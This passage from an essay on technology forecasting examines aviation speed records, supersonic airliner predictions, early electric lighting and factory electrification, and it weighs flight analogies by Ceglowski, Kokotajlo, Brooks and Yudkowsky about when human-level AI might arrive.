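The enthusiasts often got the dates wrong. Papers Past's *Future of Flying*, a newspaper notice of 1911, reports that the French pilot Louis Paulhan expected a machine safe enough for ordinary use before the end of 1915. In 1914 the pilot Claude Grahame-White and a co-author predicted that within twenty years huge aircraft would carry hundreds of passengers from London to New York in under twenty hours. The Boeing 747 did so from 1970, 36 years late, though in much less than twenty hours. Grahame-White's forecast was therefore a worse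 guide than Pickering's to air travel in 1934, but a better one to air travel in 1970.

### The speed record

The official airspeed record is a convenient measure of how quickly aircraft improved. The research group AI Impacts examined it as one of 37 technology trends. Its *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976, using figures from Wikipedia that the group did not verify. It counts only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, which excludes the X-15, a rocket plane that reached 4,520 mph in 1967 after a bomber carried it into the air.

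The group was looking for discontinuities, single advances worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. It found one larger than ten years. Up to 1955, when an American fighter reached 822 mph, the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year. In March 1956 a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, flew at 1,132 mph. The gain was

(1,132 − 822) / 16 ≈ 19 years of progress,

and it came in about seven months. From then until 1965 the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year, eight times the old rate.

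The figure of 19 years depends on measuring progress in miles per hour. In percentage terms, the record had grown by about 6% a year since Wilbur's long flight at 37 mph in 1905, so the Fairey Delta 2's 38% jump was worth only about five years of progress. AI Impacts treated the earlier trend as a straight line, which is reasonable for this series, but the jump would hardly stand out against an exponential trend.

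The rapid growth did not last. The record stood at 2,070 mph in 1965 and 2,193 mph in 1976, when an SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set it, and nobody has broken it in the fifty years since. A forecaster in 1965 could have made any of these three predictions:

| Forecast from the 1965 record | For 1976 | For 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 2,070 mph | 2,070 mph |
| Same trend, at the rate up to 1955 | 2,246 mph | 3,046 mph |
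| Same trend, at the rate since 1955 | 3,489 mph | 9,939 mph |
| Actual record | 2,193 mph | 2,193 mph |

The most recent rate gave by far the worst forecasts. The no-change forecast is the best for 2026, though the older, slower trend was slightly better for 1976. Forecasts made ten years earlier, in 1955, would instead have been too low. For 1965, a no-change forecast would have been 822 mph and a same-trend forecast 982 mph, both less than half the true figure.

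People had also wrongly declared progress nearly finished. In January 1928 The Atlantic Monthly quoted a Major de Havilland as expecting no revolutionary change in airplanes because design was "more or less stabilized". This was presumably the manufacturer Geoffrey de Havilland, whose company flew the first jet airliner 21 years later. In June 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that a gas turbine light enough for an airplane seemed impossible with existing materials, although a jet had already flown in Germany in 1939. Someone in the 1960s who predicted a plateau, meaning a long period in which a measure that had been rising fast stays roughly level, would have been making a kind of forecast with a poor record.

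### The supersonic fleet

Airliners had also become faster, though they lagged behind the speed record. The programmer Maciej Ceglowski lists their speeds in *Web Design* (2014), the text of a talk to designers, on Idle Words. The Junkers G-24 of the 1920s flew at about 105 mph, the DC-3 of the 1930s at 205, the Stratocruiser of the 1940s at 300 and the Boeing 707 of the 1950s at nearly 620. Supersonic airliners seemed the obvious next step, and by the mid-1960s the British and French, the Soviet Union and the United States were all working on them.

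In September 1966 Boeing showed journalists a mockup of its design for a supersonic airliner. Lockheed had a rival design, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. *U.S. Seeks to Enter the Supersonic Transport Business* (Downs, 1967), a correspondent's report for ABC, recounts that the Federal Aviation Agency then chose Boeing after a two-and-a-half-year study involving more than thirty airlines and two hundred engineers and experts. The Boeing 2707 was to cruise at nearly 1,800 mph, 2.7 times the speed of sound. Boeing planned to build it of titanium because air friction would heat its surface to about 500 degrees Fahrenheit.

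The industry expected to sell these aircraft in large numbers. Speakers at a 1967 technical conference of the International Air Transport Association predicted a market for 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service. British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected its own share to be "at least 250".

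Congress stopped paying for the 2707 in March 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. Pan American and TWA gave up their options on Concorde in January 1973. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France, and the Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The market forecast was too high by a factor of nearly 90, counting only Concorde, and British Aircraft Corporation's apparently modest forecast was too high by a factor of about 18. The forecasters had much better evidence than Grahame-White in 1914, because prototypes were under construction and airlines were interested. They were right that supersonic airliners could work, but they overestimated how widely they would be adopted because they assumed that travellers would buy more speed, as they always had.

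Boeing had assumed the same when it planned the 747. Ceglowski recounts that the company's best engineers got themselves assigned to the supersonic project and left the 747 to what he calls the B team. The 747 was meant to carry passengers until the supersonic 2707 arrived, and then become a freighter. Boeing gave it a hump so that crews could load cargo more easily. The company built the 747 for more than fifty years. The last one, delivered in 2023, was a freighter, but by then airlines had replaced the passenger version with smaller subsonic jets.

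Pan American also took reservations for flights to the Moon, and according to Idle Words the waiting list passed 90,000 names. The list is evidence of public enthusiasm, but joining was free, so it is weak evidence of demand.

A later study, *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, described a more modest future for ordinary jets. It forecast that new intercontinental airliners, ready to replace the first jets around 1990, would carry 200 to 400 people at up to 85% of the speed of sound. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, fits that description. The study underestimated range, giving a maximum of 6,500 nautical miles, about a thousand less than a 787's.

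### Ceglowski's argument from the airplane to the internet

In a 2014 talk, Ceglowski asked his audience to imagine a Boeing engineer in 1965 who had seen airliners grow steadily faster since his childhood. The engineer would have expected routine supersonic travel by 2014, and probably a base on the Moon. Instead he would have found the 787, which looks much like the 707 and flies slightly slower.

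Ceglowski gives three reasons for the plateau. The first is diminishing returns, because each increase in speed required more exotic materials and far more fuel. The second is unexpected harm, chiefly the sonic boom and damage to the ozone layer. The third is that existing airplanes were good enough, since few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

He then finds the same three things in computing. Processors became faster every year until about 2005, when Intel was working on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts of heat. Intel stopped trying to raise the speed and instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which help only if programmers write software to use them. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip also made factories more expensive. Putting everything online was having troubling social effects. And people were happily moving from desktop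 computers to less powerful laptops and phones, because these were good enough for taking pictures and browsing. He says Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor, just as Boeing could build an airliner that flies at three times the speed of sound, but neither company will do so.

From this he predicts that the internet of 2060 will look "recognizably the same" as that of 2014, "unless we screw it up". He welcomes this because designers could concentrate on making existing technology cheaper and available to everyone.

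His first and third reasons about aviation are sound, but the second needs correcting because the harm was not really unexpected. The Air Force tested public reactions to sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, two years before the government chose Boeing. In October 1966 the general in charge of the programme asked Boeing whether the aircraft would make much more money if its designers could ignore the boom and plan only for flights over water. Scientists had only predicted the ozone damage, and for a large fleet that nobody built.

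It is also easier to judge afterwards whether an existing technology was "good enough". *The Limits of Flight*, published in The Dominion in October 1908, reported a famous scientist's view that the glamour of flying came from ancestral notions, formed before steam transport had developed as far as it had by then. He thought airships would be useful only in a few unimportant cases. His argument is close to Ceglowski's third reason, with the train in place of the subsonic jet, and it failed because airplanes eventually saved far more time than anyone could foresee in 1908.

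### How the 2060 forecast is doing

Twelve years into the 46-year forecast, its narrow claim about processors has held. The fastest desktop chips run at about 6 GHz in short bursts, far below 20 GHz. Someone from 2014 would also find today's phones and internet easy to use. Phones look much the same, people still follow links in browsers and send email, and the basic protocols that Ceglowski described as forty years old are still in use after more than fifty.

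His claim that the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people did not need it has held up poorly. Nvidia, which makes the chips most used for artificial intelligence, increased its sales of data-centre products from about $0.3 billion in its 2015 financial year to $115 billion in its 2025 financial year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount of computation behind leading AI systems had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. At the lower rate, it grows about a million-fold in ten years (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576).

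Engineers achieved this even though the obstacle Ceglowski described remained. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2022, runs at less than 2 GHz but does an enormous number of calculations at once. It draws up to 700 watts, giving off more than four times the heat that deterred Intel. That was worth paying for because AI systems kept improving as developers trained them with more computation. Ceglowski was right that people browsing the web had little use for more computing power, but he was wrong to infer that nobody else would want it, and AI companies became the kind of customer that supersonic airliners never had.

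He was also wrong about artificial intelligence. He said that anyone doing serious work in the field would describe progress as slow and linear, and he cited a simulated worm with 302 neurons as the state of the art. The worm simulation was a poor measure of progress even then, because image-recognition programs had improved abruptly in 2012. Programs now write working software and hold long conversations, which none could do in 2014.

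None of this settles the forecast for 2060, partly because "recognizably the same" is so vague. A chatbot's question box looks like a search page from 2014, although the software behind it handles the question very differently. Ceglowski may well turn out to be right if he meant how the internet looks, but his forecast already looks less likely to hold if he meant what people can do with it.

### What changed while speed stood still

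His main example has the same ambiguity. Airliners cruise no faster than the 707 did, but other figures would have surprised the engineer of 1965 much more.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner cruising speed | about 600 mph (707, 1958) | about 560 mph (787, 2011) |
| Airline passengers worldwide, per year | about 310 million (1970) | about 4.5 billion (2019) |
| Average US domestic fare, in 2019 dollars | about $490 (1995) | about $355 (2019) |
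| Risk of a passenger dying, per boarding | 1 in 350,000 (1968–77) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–22) |

Passenger numbers grew more than fourteenfold while the world's population roughly doubled. The fares leave out charges for bags and other extras, which were rarer in 1995, so the cost of flying fell somewhat less than the fares suggest. The safety figures, from Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague, imply that flying became about 39 times safer per trip.

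A no-change forecast made around 1970 would therefore have been very accurate about speed but badly wrong about passenger numbers and safety. Ceglowski cites his eleven-hour flight from Switzerland to San Francisco, which cost about a thousand dollars, as evidence that aviation stopped advancing once it was good enough. The flight is equally good evidence of how far fares had fallen since 1939, when a ticket cost $675, the price of a car.

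The plateau in speed may not be permanent. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and some people in the industry say the ban, rather than a lack of customers, is why Concorde has had no successor. In January 2025 a small test aircraft from the American company Boom broke the sound barrier. That June President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to replace the ban with a noise limit, and in October NASA first flew the X-59, an aircraft designed to reduce the sonic boom to a thump. Boom plans an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers that would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde. To help pay for it, the company announced in December 2025 that it would sell a version of the engine as a generator for AI data centres. As of 2026, no airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired in 2003.

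## How the airplane is used to argue about artificial intelligence

Ceglowski drew his lesson for computing from the years when airliners stopped getting faster. Writers on artificial intelligence more often use the first airplane flight, in 1903, to argue about when, if ever, a machine will match people across the whole range of mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that such a machine could be close, Rodney Brooks that it is very far away, and Eliezer Yudkowsky that even the experts may be unable to tell how far away it is.

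### Kokotajlo on birds and brains

In the January 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses birds to argue that a common kind of argument about AI is "bogus". The argument is that human-level AI must be a long way off because the human brain is extremely complicated and nobody fully understands it.

He imagines the same debate taking place twice, once about flying machines in the late nineteenth century and once about AI. A character called Longs, who thinks flying machines will take a long time to develop, points out that birds flap while the machines have propellers and fixed wings. Longs adds that feathers may affect the air in some subtle way, and that nobody knows how birds steer or soar for miles without flapping. Much of this was true at the time, but people built airplanes without using feathers or flapping wings. Engineers still lack a complete theory of flapping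 flight.

Kokotajlo argues that evolution produces intricate designs whether or not a simple one would do. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances to kill the child. Evolution therefore had to get a lot out of a small brain and limited experience. An engineer with plenty of electricity doesn't face those limits. Even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a person does, the brain would be just as intricate as it is now.

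The brain is therefore about equally likely to be intricate whether human-level AI is easy or hard to build, so its intricacy should hardly change anyone's estimate of the difficulty. This part of the argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the history of flight. But it only removes a bad reason for expecting human-level AI to take a long time.

Kokotajlo wrote that a good reason to expect a long wait for AI would identify something that AI needs and that nobody is likely to supply soon. One candidate he considered is that people learn from far less data than AI systems do, and a machine can't learn to run a company by failing at it a million times. If researchers have tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap, the wait could be long. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't persuaded, because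 he hadn't checked its premises and suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight had to wait for machines as energy-efficient as birds.

### Did engines decide when people would fly?

Kokotajlo also makes a positive argument through another character, Shorty, who says that the "key variables" for flight were the power and weight of engines. Once an engine matched the power per pound of a bird's muscles, Shorty argues, a flying machine should have been possible, and inventors would need only a few more years to work out the details.

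Kokotajlo says he had this hunch before he had data. He looked up the Wrights' engine, found that it was close to bird muscle, and hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows engines improving over time and reaching the level of bird muscle around the date of the first flight. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented flight, but not in which decade.

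The data are rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes steam engines look worse than they were. The level for birds comes from one species. Kokotajlo reports these problems, and he is probably right that they don't change the general shape of the graph.

The engine in Samuel Langley's failed machine of 1903 is a harder test. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, Langley's assistant Charles Manly reported in March of that year that it produced 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds, or 2.3 pounds per horsepower. Google Arts & Culture puts the ratio at 2.4, the best for any engine in the world until 1906.

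The Wrights' engine was much heavier for its power. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), says it produced about 12 horsepower in flight and weighed between 140 and 180 pounds. The range probably depends on what one counts, since *Wright Engines & Props* gives about 180 pounds including water and oil.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ader, 1897 (steam) | about 7 | no sustained flight |
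| Langley, 1903 | about 2.4 | two failed launches |
| Wrights, 1903 | about 12 to 15 | sustained, controlled flight |

Weighed without water, Langley's engine gave about five times as much power per pound as the Wrights'. Hobbs, who had run engine development at Pratt & Whitney, warns against judging the two efforts by such figures. The Wrights wanted a usable engine quickly and cheaply, and built theirs in about two months, while Manly spent far more time and money to get the lightest engine he could. Hobbs's warning does justice to the Wrights as engine builders, but Langley still had much more power for the weight.

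If the Wrights' engine roughly equalled bird muscle, then Ader had far exceeded that level six years earlier. In his 1901 address, Wilbur Wright named balance and steering as the only remaining problems. Hobbs notes that Wright also said in the address that several builders had already made motors weighing half as much per horsepower as the one he had in mind.

Langley's failure shows that a good engine was not sufficient, but Kokotajlo never claimed that it was. He writes that an engine 100 times as powerful would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine work. What he claims is that more power makes it easier to find some design that works. For level flight this follows from the physics. The power a machine needs is

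P = Wv / (R × e)

where W is its weight, v its speed, R the ratio of lift to drag, and e the share of the engine's power that the propellers turn into useful thrust. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer weighed 750 pounds with its pilot and flew at about 44 feet per second, so Wv was 33,000 foot-pounds per second, or 60 horsepower. It flew on 12, so R × e was about 5. A cruder machine with half that figure would need 24 horsepower. An engine like the Wrights' would have to weigh 280 pounds or more to supply it, but one like Langley's would weigh under 60.

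A better engine can therefore make up for poor wings and propellers. But the formula leaves out balance, steering and the strength of the frame. In Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn’t Have the Right Stuff*, Smithsonian curator Peter Jakab blames the failure of Langley's airplane on his mistaken ideas about power and a poor control system. Engineers at the University of Toronto concluded from wind-tunnel tests in 2004 that the launch put more load on the wings than they could bear.

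In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting Orville Wright over patents, rebuilt Langley's machine with stronger wings. The old engine, now giving only about 35 horsepower, lifted it for hops of 150 feet at most. With an 80-horsepower engine it flew for up to 20 miles, but the extra power did not make it easy to steer, and no pilot managed to turn it by more than a few degrees. Ten years earlier the Wrights had flown four full circles on about 18 horsepower.

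Engines, then, seem to have set the earliest date at which people could fly, probably some time in the 1890s, and control determined how much longer they had to wait. The wait was short. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew an airplane in Paris in 1906, which supports Kokotajlo's view that the airplane would have been invented in the same decade without the Wrights, although the French had heard about the Wrights' gliders from Chanute. But work on control did not require an engine, and the Wrights learned it mostly on gliders. People might have learned it as early as 1880 or as late as 1920. The engine graph does not explain why the two problems were solved so close together.

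Kokotajlo himself calls flight "weak evidence" about AI. He wanted someone to study other attempts to build what nature had already produced, and said the evidence for early arrival would be strong if flight proved typical.

### Applying the threshold to AI

For AI, Shorty's key variables are the size of a neural network and how long developers train it. When Kokotajlo wrote, the largest network was about a thousandth the size of the brain. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years of when developers can train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime. Kokotajlo did not argue in the essay that these were the right variables, and he deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined.

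That vagueness matters more now. A common estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 10²⁴ over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. By this measure developers have passed the threshold, and some of the few years Shorty allows have already gone by. But the brain also has roughly 100 trillion connections, and the AI models whose sizes are public generally have well under a tenth as many adjustable numbers, so developers are still short of the threshold if it is measured by size. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the outcome can therefore make the theory fit.

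"Human-level" is just as hard to define. In 2022 the writer Alexey Guzey published a parody in which a sceptic dismisses airplanes because birds are the only "general flight" machines. The sceptic points out that no plane has thrown a goat off a cliff, as an eagle can, or matched a hummingbird in rough air, and concludes that most "bird jobs" are safe for decades. (Guzey warned readers that the AI model GPT-3 had written parts of the essay.) The parody works because nobody bought airplanes to replace eagles, and airplanes changed war and travel while failing nearly every test that a bird would pass.

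The parody is weaker as an argument about employment. Employers want machines that can do their staff's work, whereas airlines never wanted planes that could hunt, so it is sensible to check which human tasks AI cannot perform. A list of those tasks is a poor guide to whether AI will matter in other ways. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point in his 2025 post *Animals vs Ghosts*, where he suggested that AI systems might remain permanently unlike animals, perhaps as planes are unlike birds, and still change the world.

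### Brooks on airplanes and the Moon

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once led MIT's AI laboratory, agrees that AI will change the world as airplanes did. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, compares AI research from 1956 onward to balloons, kites and gliders. It compares the later arrival of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to the light engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects AI to have enormous effects on the economy, international politics and ordinary life.

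But he places human-level intelligence on the Moon. Nobody will get there by improving airplanes, because the trip requires rockets, which work on different principles. In surveys, Brooks says, he usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times longer than the next most pessimistic expert does. (He has also published dated predictions, which are easier to check.)

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is in the case of AI. If two planets have the same density and one is twice as wide, its surface gravity is twice as strong, and a rocket needs twice the speed to reach orbit. The fuel requirement grows much faster than that. A chemical rocket leaving Earth has to weigh very roughly 13 times as much at launch as it does without fuel. On a planet twice as wide, the ratio would be 13², or about 170, and on one four times as wide, 13⁴, or about 29,000. Brooks argues that people who don't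 yet know what the AI equivalent of a rocket would be can't tell which of these planets they are on.

Airplanes cannot fly to the Moon because wings and propellers need air, but Brooks does not say what deep learning would lack, which weakens his comparison. Someone who disagreed with him could instead compare reaching human-level intelligence to crossing the Atlantic. That was far beyond the Flyer's range in 1903, but Alcock and Brown did it in 1919, still using wings, propellers and petrol engines.

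Brooks admits that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works". The analogy explains his view clearly but gives others little reason to hold it. His doubts about deep learning may be well founded, but then the argument should rest on the reasons for them. A commenter on his essay also points out that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas developers can build many useful systems on the way to human-level AI and learn from each one.

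Even the dates in the analogy do not clearly support a long wait. Brooks says he is uneasy about predictions of two, three or even seven decades, but astronauts landed on the Moon 66 years after the Wrights' first flight. He puts AI's equivalent of that flight at around 2010, and adding the same 66 years gives 2076. Rocket developers also did not wait for airplanes to mature. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the basic equation for rocket travel in 1903, the year the Wrights first flew. Brooks presumably did not mean his analogy as a timetable, but it shows that needing a different principle does not always mean a very long delay.

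### Yudkowsky on experts who see nothing coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, uses the history of flight to argue that major technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to scientists working on them. People who wait for experts to agree that human-level AI is close may therefore wait too long to prepare.

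One of Yudkowsky's two examples is Wilbur Wright's poorly attested remark that people would not fly for fifty years. The other is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who Yudkowsky writes was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first such reaction.

The figure seems to come from the recollections of the physicist Leo Szilard, published in *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts* (1978). Early in 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached New York, Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to see Fermi. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant by that, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it.

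Fermi's 10% estimate left the possibility open. It would get a Brier score of (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, which is bad, but one question cannot show whether he was a bad forecaster. He also changed his mind quickly. Within about two months, teams in New York and Paris, including his own, had found that splitting uranium releases new neutrons, and that summer he was discussing how to build a reactor. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years away, but admits that he did not keep the citation.

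Other writers prefer the example of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On 11 September 1933 he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Szilard, then living in London, read the report in The Times the next morning. He recalled that the remark annoyed him, and that soon afterwards he thought of a chain reaction while crossing a street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could keep a reaction going. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

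Both halves of this story need qualifying. In the passage that The Times reported, Rutherford was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Almost all the protons missed, and he was right that this was a hopeless way to produce power. According to the historian John Jenkin, he also privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject. Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction in 1934 without knowing which element would make it work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty, which held the patent, suggesting that it be withdrawn. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in Berlin only days before, but Szilard had not yet heard. This is a better example for Yudkowsky than either of his own, because Szilard gave up on his patent just as other people made the discovery it needed.

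All these examples have the selection bias that affects books of foolish predictions. People remember the doubts of Fermi and Rutherford because the breakthrough came. In a MetaFilter discussion of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a commenter objected that AI has had the opposite problem, having been "ten years away" for longer than the commenter had been alive. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection, granting that when experts say "fifty years" it is no sign that a breakthrough is near, since they had already been saying it for decades.

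An invented example shows how much of his argument survives. Suppose that before hearing from any experts, someone thinks a technology has a 5% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts would call it distant 80% of the time if it were really that close, and 95% of the time if it were not. After the experts call it distant, the chance that it is close is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.2%.

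The experts' doubt barely changes the estimate. Yudkowsky is right that it does not rule out an early date, if experts really do express doubt so often when a breakthrough is close. But it is not evidence for an early date either, and the estimate still depends mostly on the original 5%, which has to be based on something other than the experts' doubt.

### Szilard's threshold

In 1933 Szilard identified the quantity that mattered and the value it had to reach, which none of the three arguments about AI quite does. Physicists call it k, the average number of neutrons in one generation of a reaction for each neutron in the generation before. After fifty generations, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about five if k is 0.9 and grow to about 117,000 if k is 1.1. The threshold is exactly 1, which follows from repeated multiplication rather than from a likeness to an earlier invention.

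Enrico Fermi's group could measure its progress towards a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which requires a neutron multiplication factor, k, of at least 1. Their first large test assembly, in 1941, implied a k of about 0.87 for a reactor of that design. They used purer materials and improved the layout, and on 2 December 1942 their reactor in Chicago reached about 1.0006. Anyone who saw their secret reports during those months had good reason to expect success soon, but outsiders had almost no way of knowing it was close.

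Of the arguments about AI, Kokotajlo's comes closest to this standard. He chose a driver before collecting his engine data, though he already knew when people had flown, and he proposed a threshold for AI. To turn his argument into a forecast that could fail, he would have to choose one measure of brain size and training, say how many years count as "a few", and define what the resulting machine must be able to do. Brooks could make his claim testable by naming a task that deep learning will never master, however large the networks become. To test Yudkowsky's claim, someone would have to list technologies that experts called decades away at a given date, without knowing which of them later arrived, and then count how many arrived within five years.

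## Electricity: a large change that took decades

People mostly cite the airplane to argue about whether a technology is feasible, but they usually cite electricity to argue about how technologies spread and what effects they have. Thomas Edison's company was supplying electric light from a central station in New York by September 1882, but productivity in American factories did not rise quickly until the 1920s. Electric light also had sceptics, one of whom, like Newcomb, published his calculation.

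### Dividing the electric light

In 1878 the only practical electric lights were arc lamps, in which a current jumps between two carbon rods. One arc gave as much light as dozens of gas burners, so arc lamps suited large spaces such as railway stations but were too bright for a bedroom. Engineers wanted to run many small lights from one current, a problem they called the "subdivision" of the electric light. Edison did not yet have a lamp that lasted, but in September 1878 he announced that he had solved the problem, and shares in gas companies plummeted.

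The next spring the House of Commons set up a committee to consider whether town councils and gas companies should be allowed to supply electric light, as UK Parliament's *Lighting by Electricity* records. Lyon Playfair chaired the committee, and its proceedings and evidence fill 249 pages in the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* (1879). Many scientists testified, according to a newspaper clipping in the Thomas A. Edison Papers.

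Collections of bad predictions often say that a parliamentary committee of 1878 found Edison's ideas "good enough for our transatlantic friends" but unworthy of practical or scientific men. The committee did not exist until 1879, and the quotation usually appears without a page number, so it deserves the same suspicion as the remark attributed to Foch. Some of the testimony was very hopeful. William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin and had no faith in flying machines, told the committee that copper wires could carry power from Niagara Falls for hundreds of miles. The committee advised that it was too early to give private electric companies general powers to dig up the streets. Parliament passed an Electric Lighting Act three years later.

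The clearest denial came from William Preece, a Post Office engineer and one of the best-known electricians in England. In a lecture in February 1879 he called the subdivision of the light "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. He had calculated that each lamp's brightness would fall with the square of the number of lamps, or faster.

His reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Suppose a generator gives a fixed voltage E, the generator and main wires have a resistance r, and n lamps, each with resistance R, sit side by side on the circuit. Each lamp then receives the power

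P = E²R / (nr + R)²

If nr is much larger than R, the power of each lamp is close to E²R / (n²r²), so doubling the number of lamps cuts it to a quarter. This is Preece's result, and it is correct for such a circuit. But if R is much larger than nr, the power of each lamp is close to E²/R, which does not depend on the number of lamps. The table uses invented resistances to show the fraction of its original power that a lamp retains as more lamps are added.

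| Generator and mains | Each lamp | With 10 lamps | With 100 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ohm | 1 ohm | 3% | 0.04% |
| 1 ohm | 100 ohms | 84% | 26% |
| 0.01 ohm | 100 ohms | 99.8% | 98% |

Edison's team built generators with very little internal resistance and looked for a lamp with high resistance, which would save copper. A 100-watt lamp with a resistance of 1 ohm needs 10 amperes at 10 volts, while one with a resistance of 100 ohms needs 1 ampere at 100 volts. The heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current, so the second lamp wastes a hundredth as much in the same wire, or allows a wire with a hundredth of the copper for the same loss. Most earlier inventors had used thick carbon rods with a resistance of a few ohms, and the copper needed to supply a whole district of such lamps would have been very expensive.

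Like Newcomb and Pickering, Preece mistook the limit of one design for a limit on every design.

Doubts about the lamp itself were more reasonable, because a high-resistance filament has to be thin, and thin filaments burned out. Edison had announced success with platinum before he turned to carbon in October 1879. In January 1880 The Engineer, a British trade magazine, discussed "Mr Edison's latest electric light" and refused to believe in the Edison whom the New York Herald described. Five years later The Spectator said that the English chemist Joseph Swan had patented a lamp with nearly all the same merits about twenty-five years earlier, when "the time was not ripe". Swan's early lamp was not that good, because it lacked a good vacuum and burned out quickly. But The Spectator was right about the timing, since a lamp was of little use until there were also good vacuum pumps and efficient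 generators.

Preece had also claimed that electricity from a central station could never replace gas for lighting homes. Within about three years it was shown to be feasible, but gas remained the more common household light for much longer. Only 3% of American homes had electric light at the end of the century, according to figures from the economic historian Paul David cited in James Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). The share did not reach half until the 1920s. Investors who sold their gas shares in the panic of 1878 were right that the technology would work, but they expected its effects decades too soon.

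### From one engine to hundreds of motors

Electric power spread through factories just as slowly. Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes the earlier system for driving machines. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to shorter shafts, and those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran to other storeys through holes in the floors, and fire could spread through them too. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

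Manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883, and at first they put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. In the 1890s some factories divided the shafting into short sections, each with its own motor. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. This arrangement, called group drive, let one department run while another stood idle. A few firms were already trying unit drive, which put a separate motor on each machine and eliminated the shafts.

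An owner who looked only at the fuel bill had little reason to change. Devine reports that group drive typically used 20 to 25% less coal, but power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of producing anything. Even the largest of these savings came to

0.25 × 3% = 0.75%

of total cost. The real gains came from what a factory could do without shafts. Managers could place machines in the order in which work passed through them, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter buildings because the roof no longer carried the shafting. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machines and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

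These reports came from enthusiasts at firms that adopted early, but they show that some people understood the advantages about twenty years before the national figures changed. But unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest work. One engineer was still defending group drive in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn its line shafts until 1962.

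The next table combines Devine's figures for electricity's share of factory power with the 1919 figure from *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). The growth rates are calculated from an index of output per hour that Devine reprints.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 1.4% a year |
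| 1909 | 25% | 1.3% a year |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 1.1% a year |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 5.6% a year |

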